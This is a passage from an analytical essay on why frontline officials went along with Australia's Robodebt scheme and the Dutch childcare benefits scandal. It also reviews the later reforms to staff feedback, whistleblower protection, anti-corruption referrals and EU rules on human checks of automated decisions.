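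Johnson reported that anonymous staff told the Commission they had known the debts were illegal, which is evidence against this explanation. But an officer can recognise a false debt from a file without knowing whether the Social Security Act lets the department raise it. Many people would have assumed that someone more senior had checked. Even Bundy did, so it would be understandable for a new recruit in a call centre to assume the same.

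### Suspicion of recipients

In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test for automation bias and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The researchers use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype they already hold.

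The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. They may be right, but the civil servants could also have differed from the earlier participants even before the scandal, or have guessed what the researchers were looking for. A hypothetical decision about a teacher, made after the scandal, is weak evidence of how Toeslagen employees thought about parents in 2014.

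The documents from that period are more informative. CAF's "80/20" rule of thumb and the staff's choice of nationality as a risk indicator both date from before the scandal broke. Suspicion was therefore part of the work at Toeslagen, especially for those who chose whom to investigate. It is unknown how far it spread to staff who checked ordinary contracts and invoices.

Ministers encouraged a similar attitude in Australia. In her preface to the Royal Commission's report, Catherine Holmes wrote that politicians set public attitudes to welfare recipients, and urged them to stop presenting taxpayers and recipients as opponents, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Ministers' talk of fraud does not seem to have persuaded the compliance officers who testified. Craig Simpson had seen hardly any dishonesty in his cases, and Taylor thought the department itself was stealing.

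However, recipients could suffer from this suspicion even when officials did not share it. The suspicion was built into the rules for the Australian "recovery fee" and the Dutch label of intent or gross negligence, so an employee who thought a person was honest could still process them as someone at fault.

### Obedience and fear of reprisal

Holmes was struck by how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings. Riotact reported that Andrew Podger, a former Australian Public Service Commissioner who wrote an expert report for her inquiry, described a culture in which department heads feared losing their jobs if they gave ministers unwelcome advice. He thought senior officials needed more protection, including from bullying by ministers' staff.

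Renée Leon's case may have reinforced that fear. She told ministers in 2019 that averaging was unlawful, and lost her post as department head early the next year. Pearls and Irritations' *The APSC's Robodebt code of conduct inquiry* argues that she almost certainly lost it because of that advice. The link is uncertain, because the government was merging departments at the time and several other department heads also lost their posts, but other officials could easily have drawn the same conclusion.

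InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) reports that the conduct taskforce found senior leaders had been intimidating and had created a culture in which lower-ranking employees felt unable to raise risks. People often treated criticism as a delay to government policy. This is consistent with the anonymous submissions from staff who still feared repercussions in 2023, and with the expectation that people would speak more freely when nobody could identify them.

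Besides fear, officials may have stayed silent because speaking up seemed pointless. Taylor did speak up, and the main response she described was indifference. The Canberra Times wrote that she retired from a public service she judged callously indifferent to the people it served. A colleague who watched this happen might have said nothing even if nobody had threatened them. The two motives would be very hard to tell apart in the records, since both leave the same lack of complaints.

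The Dutch evidence points more to routine obedience than to intimidation. An employee who followed the required steps met Toeslagen's own standard for doing the job well, even when the result was absurd. Palmen's departure does not show that Toeslagen punished people for objecting.

### The dispute over individual responsibility

People who regard frontline staff as participants in the schemes can point to their legal duties. Much of Podger's *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* covers these duties, because Holmes had asked him to set out what the law expects of individual public servants. He summarised them in *‘Accountability’ of the Public Service*, published in Pearls and Irritations. Department heads have the most extensive duties, under two separate laws. Senior executives must promote the public service's values, including by personal example. Employees of every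 rank must uphold those values.

Under Australia's Public Service Act, employees must act honestly and carefully and obey the law. They must follow directions from superiors, but only if the directions are lawful and reasonable. The Act therefore did not require compliance officers to carry out an order to raise an unlawful debt.

An officer who refused would have had to be right about a legal question on which DSS's own advice had changed between 2014 and 2017. It is unreasonable to expect that of someone hired to process income reviews. It is more reasonable to expect an officer who sees a false debt to report it, as Taylor did, because that takes honesty and some care but no legal training. An officer who had reported the problem once and got no reply had also done much of what the law could fairly require.

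Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, made the best-known argument on the other side. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she described how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that operator had little control over it. She compared the operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

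Robodebt staff fit this description because they had to defend figures to the public that they had not calculated. Some senior officials also came close to using junior staff to shield themselves from blame. InDaily reported that the taskforce found these officials had delegated large and unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff, then cited this to explain why the department had paid too little attention to legal and ethical risks.

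But in Australia, official blame fell mostly on those at the top. The Royal Commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name, and the conduct taskforce named two former department heads, Campbell and Leon. Frontline staff faced anger and distress but were not formally blamed. Elish's idea therefore explains their daily experience better than it explains the inquiries' conclusions.

Both sides could probably accept that holding someone responsible for a system's behaviour requires tracing it to a person who understood it and could influence it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this condition tracing. Many compliance officers understood averaging well but could not influence its use. Campbell could influence it and, if Holmes was right about what she knew, also understood it. The hardest cases are middle-ranking officials, such as team leaders and assistant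 directors, who could have passed a complaint upwards but not ended the scheme.

Blame also risks becoming so general that it applies to nobody. The taskforce concluded that no single person was accountable for Robodebt and that many individual failures had added up. Richard Mulgan, a scholar of public accountability, wrote *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (2024). The Susan McKinnon Foundation (2024), which announced the paper, described the officials' failings as collective weaknesses that predated the scheme and remained in the public service afterwards. The foundation wanted a renewed emphasis on values and culture as well as structural reform.

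The Pearls and Irritations article on the conduct inquiry criticised the taskforce for naming only two of the people found in breach, even though Holmes had publicly identified everyone she thought had failed in their duties. The complaint has some merit, because a compliance officer trying to learn what the public service would no longer tolerate could read that 12 people had broken the rules but could not connect most of the breaches to a particular manager.

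### Limits of the testimony

Holmes warned that the staff who came forward did not speak for everyone. Staff who had trusted the figures or thought most recipients were cheating had little to gain by saying so to a royal commission. The Australian evidence therefore probably understates how common trust in the system and suspicion of recipients were, and these are the two of the five explanations that it supports least.

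Most of the testimony, not only the anonymous submissions, was given after the schemes had collapsed, so hindsight is a problem. Emails and memos from the time avoid that problem, but they include only what people chose to write down, and employees who were afraid would have left things out.

The inquiries also focused mainly on people of higher rank. The National Anti-Corruption Commission confined its investigation to specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. The Dutch questioning committee of 2020 concentrated on ministers and top officials, and PwC traced a single memo. These choices made sense for establishing who had known about the problems, but they produced much less evidence about the daily work of processing teams.

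None of the three main inquiries surveyed the staff who had stayed silent, so nobody can say what proportion trusted the results, feared their managers or assumed that the law left them no choice. The gap is especially large for the labour-hire workers who joined Robodebt from 2018, because their reasons for going along may have been quite different from those of the experienced officers who testified.

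## What changed for staff after the inquiries

Staff under both schemes could often see that a result was wrong but could not change it, and those who reported it rarely got a useful answer. Australian reforms since then have dealt mainly with how staff report problems, while Dutch reforms have given officials more power to soften a decision. Neither government promised frontline staff a new right to refuse to apply a decision.

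### Listening to Australian staff

Holmes recommended that Services Australia hold "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff when it designs and introduces new programmes (recommendation 13.1). She also recommended better ways for staff to give feedback and a process for managers to review and respond to it (13.2). The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), it promised that Services Australia would seek out frontline staff's experience and use it to design services. It also said that the agency already had "a variety of mechanisms" for feedback and was committed to supporting staff input.

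That addressed only half of recommendation 13.2. Colleen Taylor had plenty of ways to complain, but nobody who received her complaint had to deal with it. The government did not promise to make managers answer such complaints, give reasons for rejecting them or show them to a lawyer. It also set no deadline or measure for either recommendation, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether anything has improved. A good measure would be how often staff warnings had changed a programme.

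Consulting staff before a launch could achieve more than asking for their feedback afterwards. Officers who had spent years collecting pay dates from employers could have explained the flaw in averaging at a single meeting in 2015. But DHS already had its own comparison showing that averaged debts were almost always wrong, so ignorance was only part of the problem. Managers would also have had to accept bad news about a measure already in the Budget.

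Recommendation 23.6 was that senior executives at Services Australia spend some time in a frontline role. The government accepted this too, and said executives already did this regularly, in service centres and on the phones. It supported similar experience for policy officials elsewhere in the public service. It did not say how long these visits should last or what executives should do with what they learned. An executive who listened to a few calls about averaged debts might have learned a great deal, but only if the officer taking the calls felt free to explain what was wrong with the debts.

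### Better access to legal information

Several other recommendations affect what officials can find out. The government agreed that Services Australia and DSS would need a system for alerting senior officials to important rulings. It also promised that the tribunal's replacement, which opened in October 2024, would have to publish decisions involving a significant conclusion of law. A reviewer today should therefore be able to find a ruling like the unpublished one of 8 March 2017 against averaging without waiting for a superior to circulate it.

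The government also accepted that departments should not leave unwelcome legal advice in draft, as DSS had done with the Clayton Utz advice. Under Holmes's recommendation, a department has three months to have a draft finalised or record why it decided not to. This would not have forced DSS to act on the advice, but someone would have had to explain in writing why it was left in draft.

The most useful promise for junior officials was probably a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. Holmes wanted the duty to apply to individual public servants as well as department heads, and the government agreed to legislate for it (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet). Someone in the position of Anne Pulford at DSS, whose superior withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman, could then say that the law required her to help, which is easier than arguing that a superior is acting improperly.

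### A legal framework for automated decisions

In Recommendation 17.1, the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how the automation worked, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, the commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

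The government accepted both recommendations, but this committed it to very little because Holmes had asked it only to consider the changes. It said it would consider opportunities for legislation and setting up a monitor. The government had not established the monitor when IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* mentioned the proposal in 2024. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

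Parliament has made one narrower change through privacy law. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will have to describe the kinds of personal information used in automated decisions that significantly affect people. The government had also agreed to a right to request meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but Parliament left that right out of the 2024 amendments.

Agencies have been slow to disclose their use of automated decision-making. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four, including Services Australia, disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. None had published a policy or guidelines on it. The office wanted agencies to disclose every type of automated decision-making, including simple calculators. A rule limited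 to artificial intelligence would not have covered Robodebt, which used division.

The review examined what agencies published, so it does not show whether Services Australia's systems are accurate or whether its staff can correct them. Publication could still help staff. A plain public account of averaging would have let Robodebt's labour-hire workers compare the method with the law.

### Protection for Australian whistleblowers

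Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013, an Australian public servant can make a protected disclosure by telling a supervisor about illegal conduct or maladministration, even without mentioning the Act. The supervisor must pass it on, and the agency normally has 90 days to investigate. The public servant can go to a journalist only in limited circumstances, usually after an inadequate internal investigation.

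Taylor's 2016 emails could reasonably have been treated as disclosures of this kind, because she wrote that officers had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. But the Act does not cover a complaint that is only a disagreement with government policy. Robodebt was a Budget measure, so a manager who wanted to avoid an investigation could easily have described her complaint as a policy disagreement.

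The government planned to reform the system in two stages. The first, in force since July 2023, strengthened protection against reprisals and required agency heads to support people who make disclosures, but it did not remove the policy exception. Calls for further protection continued in March 2026, as the title of The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) indicates. Jeannie-Marie Blake's unresolved case against the Commonwealth may show how much protection a compliance officer has in practice.

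### The anti-corruption commission's handling of the referrals

Staff are more likely to report a superior if they think the report could have consequences. On 6 July 2023 Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), according to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. The NACC had opened days earlier. In June 2024 it announced that it would not investigate any of the six people.

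IDM reproduced the NACC's reasons for not investigating. The NACC said that the Royal Commission had already explored the conduct fully and that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence itself. A further investigation could be oppressive for the people concerned and might reach a result inconsistent with the first. The NACC also could not punish anyone, whereas the public service's conduct taskforce could recommend penalties for current employees and was already looking at five of the six people. These were serious arguments, but the Royal Commission had not decided whether anyone's conduct was corrupt under the law that the NACC applies, and no other body was going to decide it.

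The decision drew more than 1,200 complaints to the NACC's Inspector, Gail Furness. She could rule on how the NACC had reached the decision, but not on whether it was right to refuse to investigate. *Mistake or misconduct?*, Sorensen's critical article on the findings, recounts that the head of the NACC, Paul Brereton, had declared a close association with one of the six and said he would stay out of decisions about that person. But he chaired the hour-long meeting in October 2023 at which the NACC decided the matter, leaving the room for eight minutes. Furness concluded that he had engaged in "officer misconduct" and recommended that someone else reconsider the referrals.

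Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, took over the reconsideration in December 2024. He decided that all six referrals raised a corruption issue and that an investigation was in the public interest. Deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the investigation, and the NACC heard the evidence in private, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In March 2026 she found serious corrupt conduct by Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson but none by the other four. The NACC did not refer anyone for criminal charges, which one of Robodebt's victims called "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026)).

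Both findings are about officials who misled people trying to check the scheme. The reasoning on Withnell is especially relevant to staff who object. In the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Kilgour accepted that by late February 2015 Withnell's colleagues might have persuaded him that the proposal needed no new law. She still found his conduct corrupt because he had deliberately misled two officials, including Murray Kimber, the DSS branch manager who thought new law was needed. So even a manager who sincerely believes an objection is mistaken may not deceive the person who raised it.

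That principle is useful, but the NACC took more than two and a half years to establish it in this case, and did so only after an inquiry into the NACC itself. The principle also doesn't help much with the more common problem of managers who don't answer objections.

### Room for hardship in Dutch benefit law

The Dutch cabinet responded to the inquiry committee on 5 December 2024, in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer. By then, Toeslagen had stopped using all-or-nothing recovery and could reduce the amount it reclaimed in individual cases. Parents could also respond before it made a decision. These changes are the clearest improvement for frontline staff in either country, but the cabinet gave no figures for how often officials had reduced the amount reclaimed.

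Officials elsewhere in social security could already waive a recovery or a fine for an "urgent reason". The cabinet wrote that agencies should use this discretion, especially when the consequences are distressing. That advice implies that some agencies were not using it, and a work instruction or a backlog of cases could easily discourage officials from doing so.

A broader Dutch change was less certain. Administrative law requires officials to avoid disproportionate results, but normally not when an act of parliament leaves them no choice. The cabinet was preparing a bill to extend this requirement to such cases, so that an official could depart from a statute whose result was plainly excessive for a particular family. Public consultation ended in July 2024, but that December the cabinet still had no money for the bill and had not sent it to the Council of State for advice. The cabinet collapsed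 in June 2025.

Its letter also gave a good reason not to rely too much on the bill. A general proportionality test cannot rescue laws that are badly thought out or too strict, so each benefit law has to be sound to begin with. Toeslagen's caseworkers, who had little legal expertise, would find it hard to decide alone when to set aside an act of parliament. With discretion, two officials might also treat the same missing receipt differently, perhaps because one trusts the parent less. Staff would need legal support and examples of past decisions as well as permission to be lenient.

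The Dutch cabinet planned to remove part of the problem by paying childcare organisations directly. Toeslagen would then have no advances to reclaim from parents, so officials would not have to decide how harshly to reclaim them.

The Dutch cabinet rejected two measures that might have helped people reach someone able to correct a mistake. The first was a right to personal contact with the government, which the committee had recommended. The cabinet thought an enforceable right would put "enormous and irresponsible" pressure on agencies, and pointed out that income tax returns alone produced several million contacts a year. It preferred to require that officials state in each decision how the person could reach them, and that they normally contact anyone who objected. The second was an extension of the deadline for objections from six weeks to a year. The cabinet rejected this because courts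 and agencies had warned that different deadlines would confuse people and prolong their uncertainty.

### Dutch channels for warnings

The cabinet's letter contained no new protection for whistleblowers, but the Netherlands had already strengthened the law in February 2023 to comply with a European directive. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee can report suspected wrongdoing to a competent outside authority without first telling the employer. Someone at Toeslagen could go directly to the data protection authority, as the informant who knew about the nationality spreadsheets did in 2017. An employer who then treats the person badly has to prove that the report was not the reason. Employers must also acknowledge an internal report within seven days and normally say within three months what they have done about it.

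That last requirement provides for the kind of answer Taylor never got. It would have helped Sandra Palmen less, because her managers had asked for her advice and discussed it. A whistleblower law that protected her for writing her memo still could not have made them follow its advice to compensate 300 families.

The cabinet described some more routine channels for warnings. Toeslagen had separated from the tax authority, and its officials now met regularly with those from the ministries responsible for its benefits to discuss problems. The interior minister would coordinate a search for rules with disproportionately harsh effects. Each ministry also had at least one contact person for members of parliament, following a 2020 revision of the rules on officials' outside contacts. The revision gave officials more room to explain facts to parliament, within the limits of ministerial responsibility.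 An official like Palmen could use the revised rules to clarify a point for a member of parliament, but they were not designed for disclosing that her managers had rejected her advice.

Of the outside bodies, the data protection authority had acted most effectively on an insider's tip. The committee wanted to raise the authority's annual budget to €100 million, but the cabinet kept it at about €49 million for 2025 and thought that investing in prevention inside government might do more good. The internal safeguards at Toeslagen had failed, so although prevention is worth funding, informants also need a regulator with enough staff to follow up their tips.

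### The committee's warning and the January 2025 debate

In February 2024, the inquiry committee warned that another scandal could happen, and in April the lower house backed all of the committee's recommendations. In October, the social affairs minister, Eddy van Hijum, answered questions from Luc Stultiens, an opposition member from GroenLinks-PvdA. Van Hijum agreed that the government must do everything it could to prevent another scandal and attributed the slow response to the change of government (Stultiens and Van Hijum, 2024, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

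Stultiens called the cabinet's response weak when parliament debated it in January 2025. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, he named Palmen's memo among the warnings that officials had ignored. He complained that the cabinet had postponed some recommendations, sent others for further study and rejected a few outright. He counted among the rejected ones the recommendation for diverse teams with enough room for officials to contradict their superiors.

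That was a little unfair, since the cabinet had endorsed inclusive recruitment and promised to return to the subject of officials' role in upholding the rule of law. But the most important gap for staff was that the cabinet did not explain in its letter how an official could safely disagree, or what a manager would have to do in response.

By late 2024 the reforms were already being tested, as Toeslagen gradually started a redesigned version of the intensive checks it had halted in 2019 and 2020 because the safeguards were inadequate. The cabinet also reported fresh signs of organised benefit abuse and said Toeslagen stopped and reclaimed the benefits in such cases (Tweede Kamer). CAF began as a response to a similar problem. Officials can now soften a recovery, but an innocent family under suspicion also needs someone to examine its case before the money stops. The cabinet acknowledged the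 danger of losing sight of people again and described the task as a search for balance, but did not explain how staff would tell honest clients from the rest.

### What European law requires of a human check

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Governments may make such decisions if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A human check can take a decision outside Article 22, so agencies have an incentive to add one. European data protection regulators say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token check is not enough.

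The EU's Court of Justice made the rule on automated decisions harder to avoid in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given someone a poor score, and a bank had refused them a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person could have been left with an agency that denied making any decision and a bank that could not explain the score.

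It is unclear whether Toeslagen's manual check would have passed this test. The score determined which parents were checked, and an official then read their paperwork and decided whether they lost the benefit. On this view, a human made the decision, even if the rule behind it was harsh. But selection could delay a payment worth thousands of euros, and an unexplained high score could make an official read the papers more suspiciously. If high-scoring parents had nearly always lost their benefit, the case would look much more like SCHUFA. The Dutch government was unsure enough about automated selection to ask the data protection authority to clarify the GDPR's terms. The GDPR has applied only since May 2018, near the end of the period when the model used nationality in its scores, although an older directive contained a similar rule.

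European law never applied to Robodebt, but Article 22 is a useful standard for assessing it. The online system of 2016 would clearly have fallen under the restriction, because it could raise a debt without an official. The manual step of February 2017 would probably not have changed that when a recipient had not replied, because the official still lacked the evidence needed to judge whether the debt existed. DHS could not have relied on the exception for decisions authorised by law either, because the law did not allow these debts.

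Article 22 protects people from decisions made without a human, so it would have been much harder to apply to the first version of Robodebt. Staff applied the average by hand in 2015, and DHS could have argued that a person had made every decision. The same problem would have arisen with CAF, where officials chose to stop the benefits of an agency's clients, and with all-or-nothing recovery. In all three cases, staff made the decisions by following bad instructions.

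Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes into more detail about what a human overseer needs. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
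- disregard or reverse its output in a particular case
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

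Toeslagen's check would very probably have failed the requirement on interpretation, because staff could not see which indicators had raised a score. Toeslagen could have fixed this by showing staff the indicators and training them. Staff would still have had to reject a contract without a postcode, because that rule did not come from the model.

Article 14 would most likely not have applied to Robodebt. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Dividing an annual income by 26 is such a rule. Even if Article 14 had applied, the official of February 2017 would not have met its standard, because an official who is aware of automation bias still needs a payslip to check a debt. Ben Green similarly objects that oversight rules can make a check that does not work look respectable.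 Article 14 at least specifies what the overseer must be able to do, so a regulator could test a check against those requirements before an agency relied on it.
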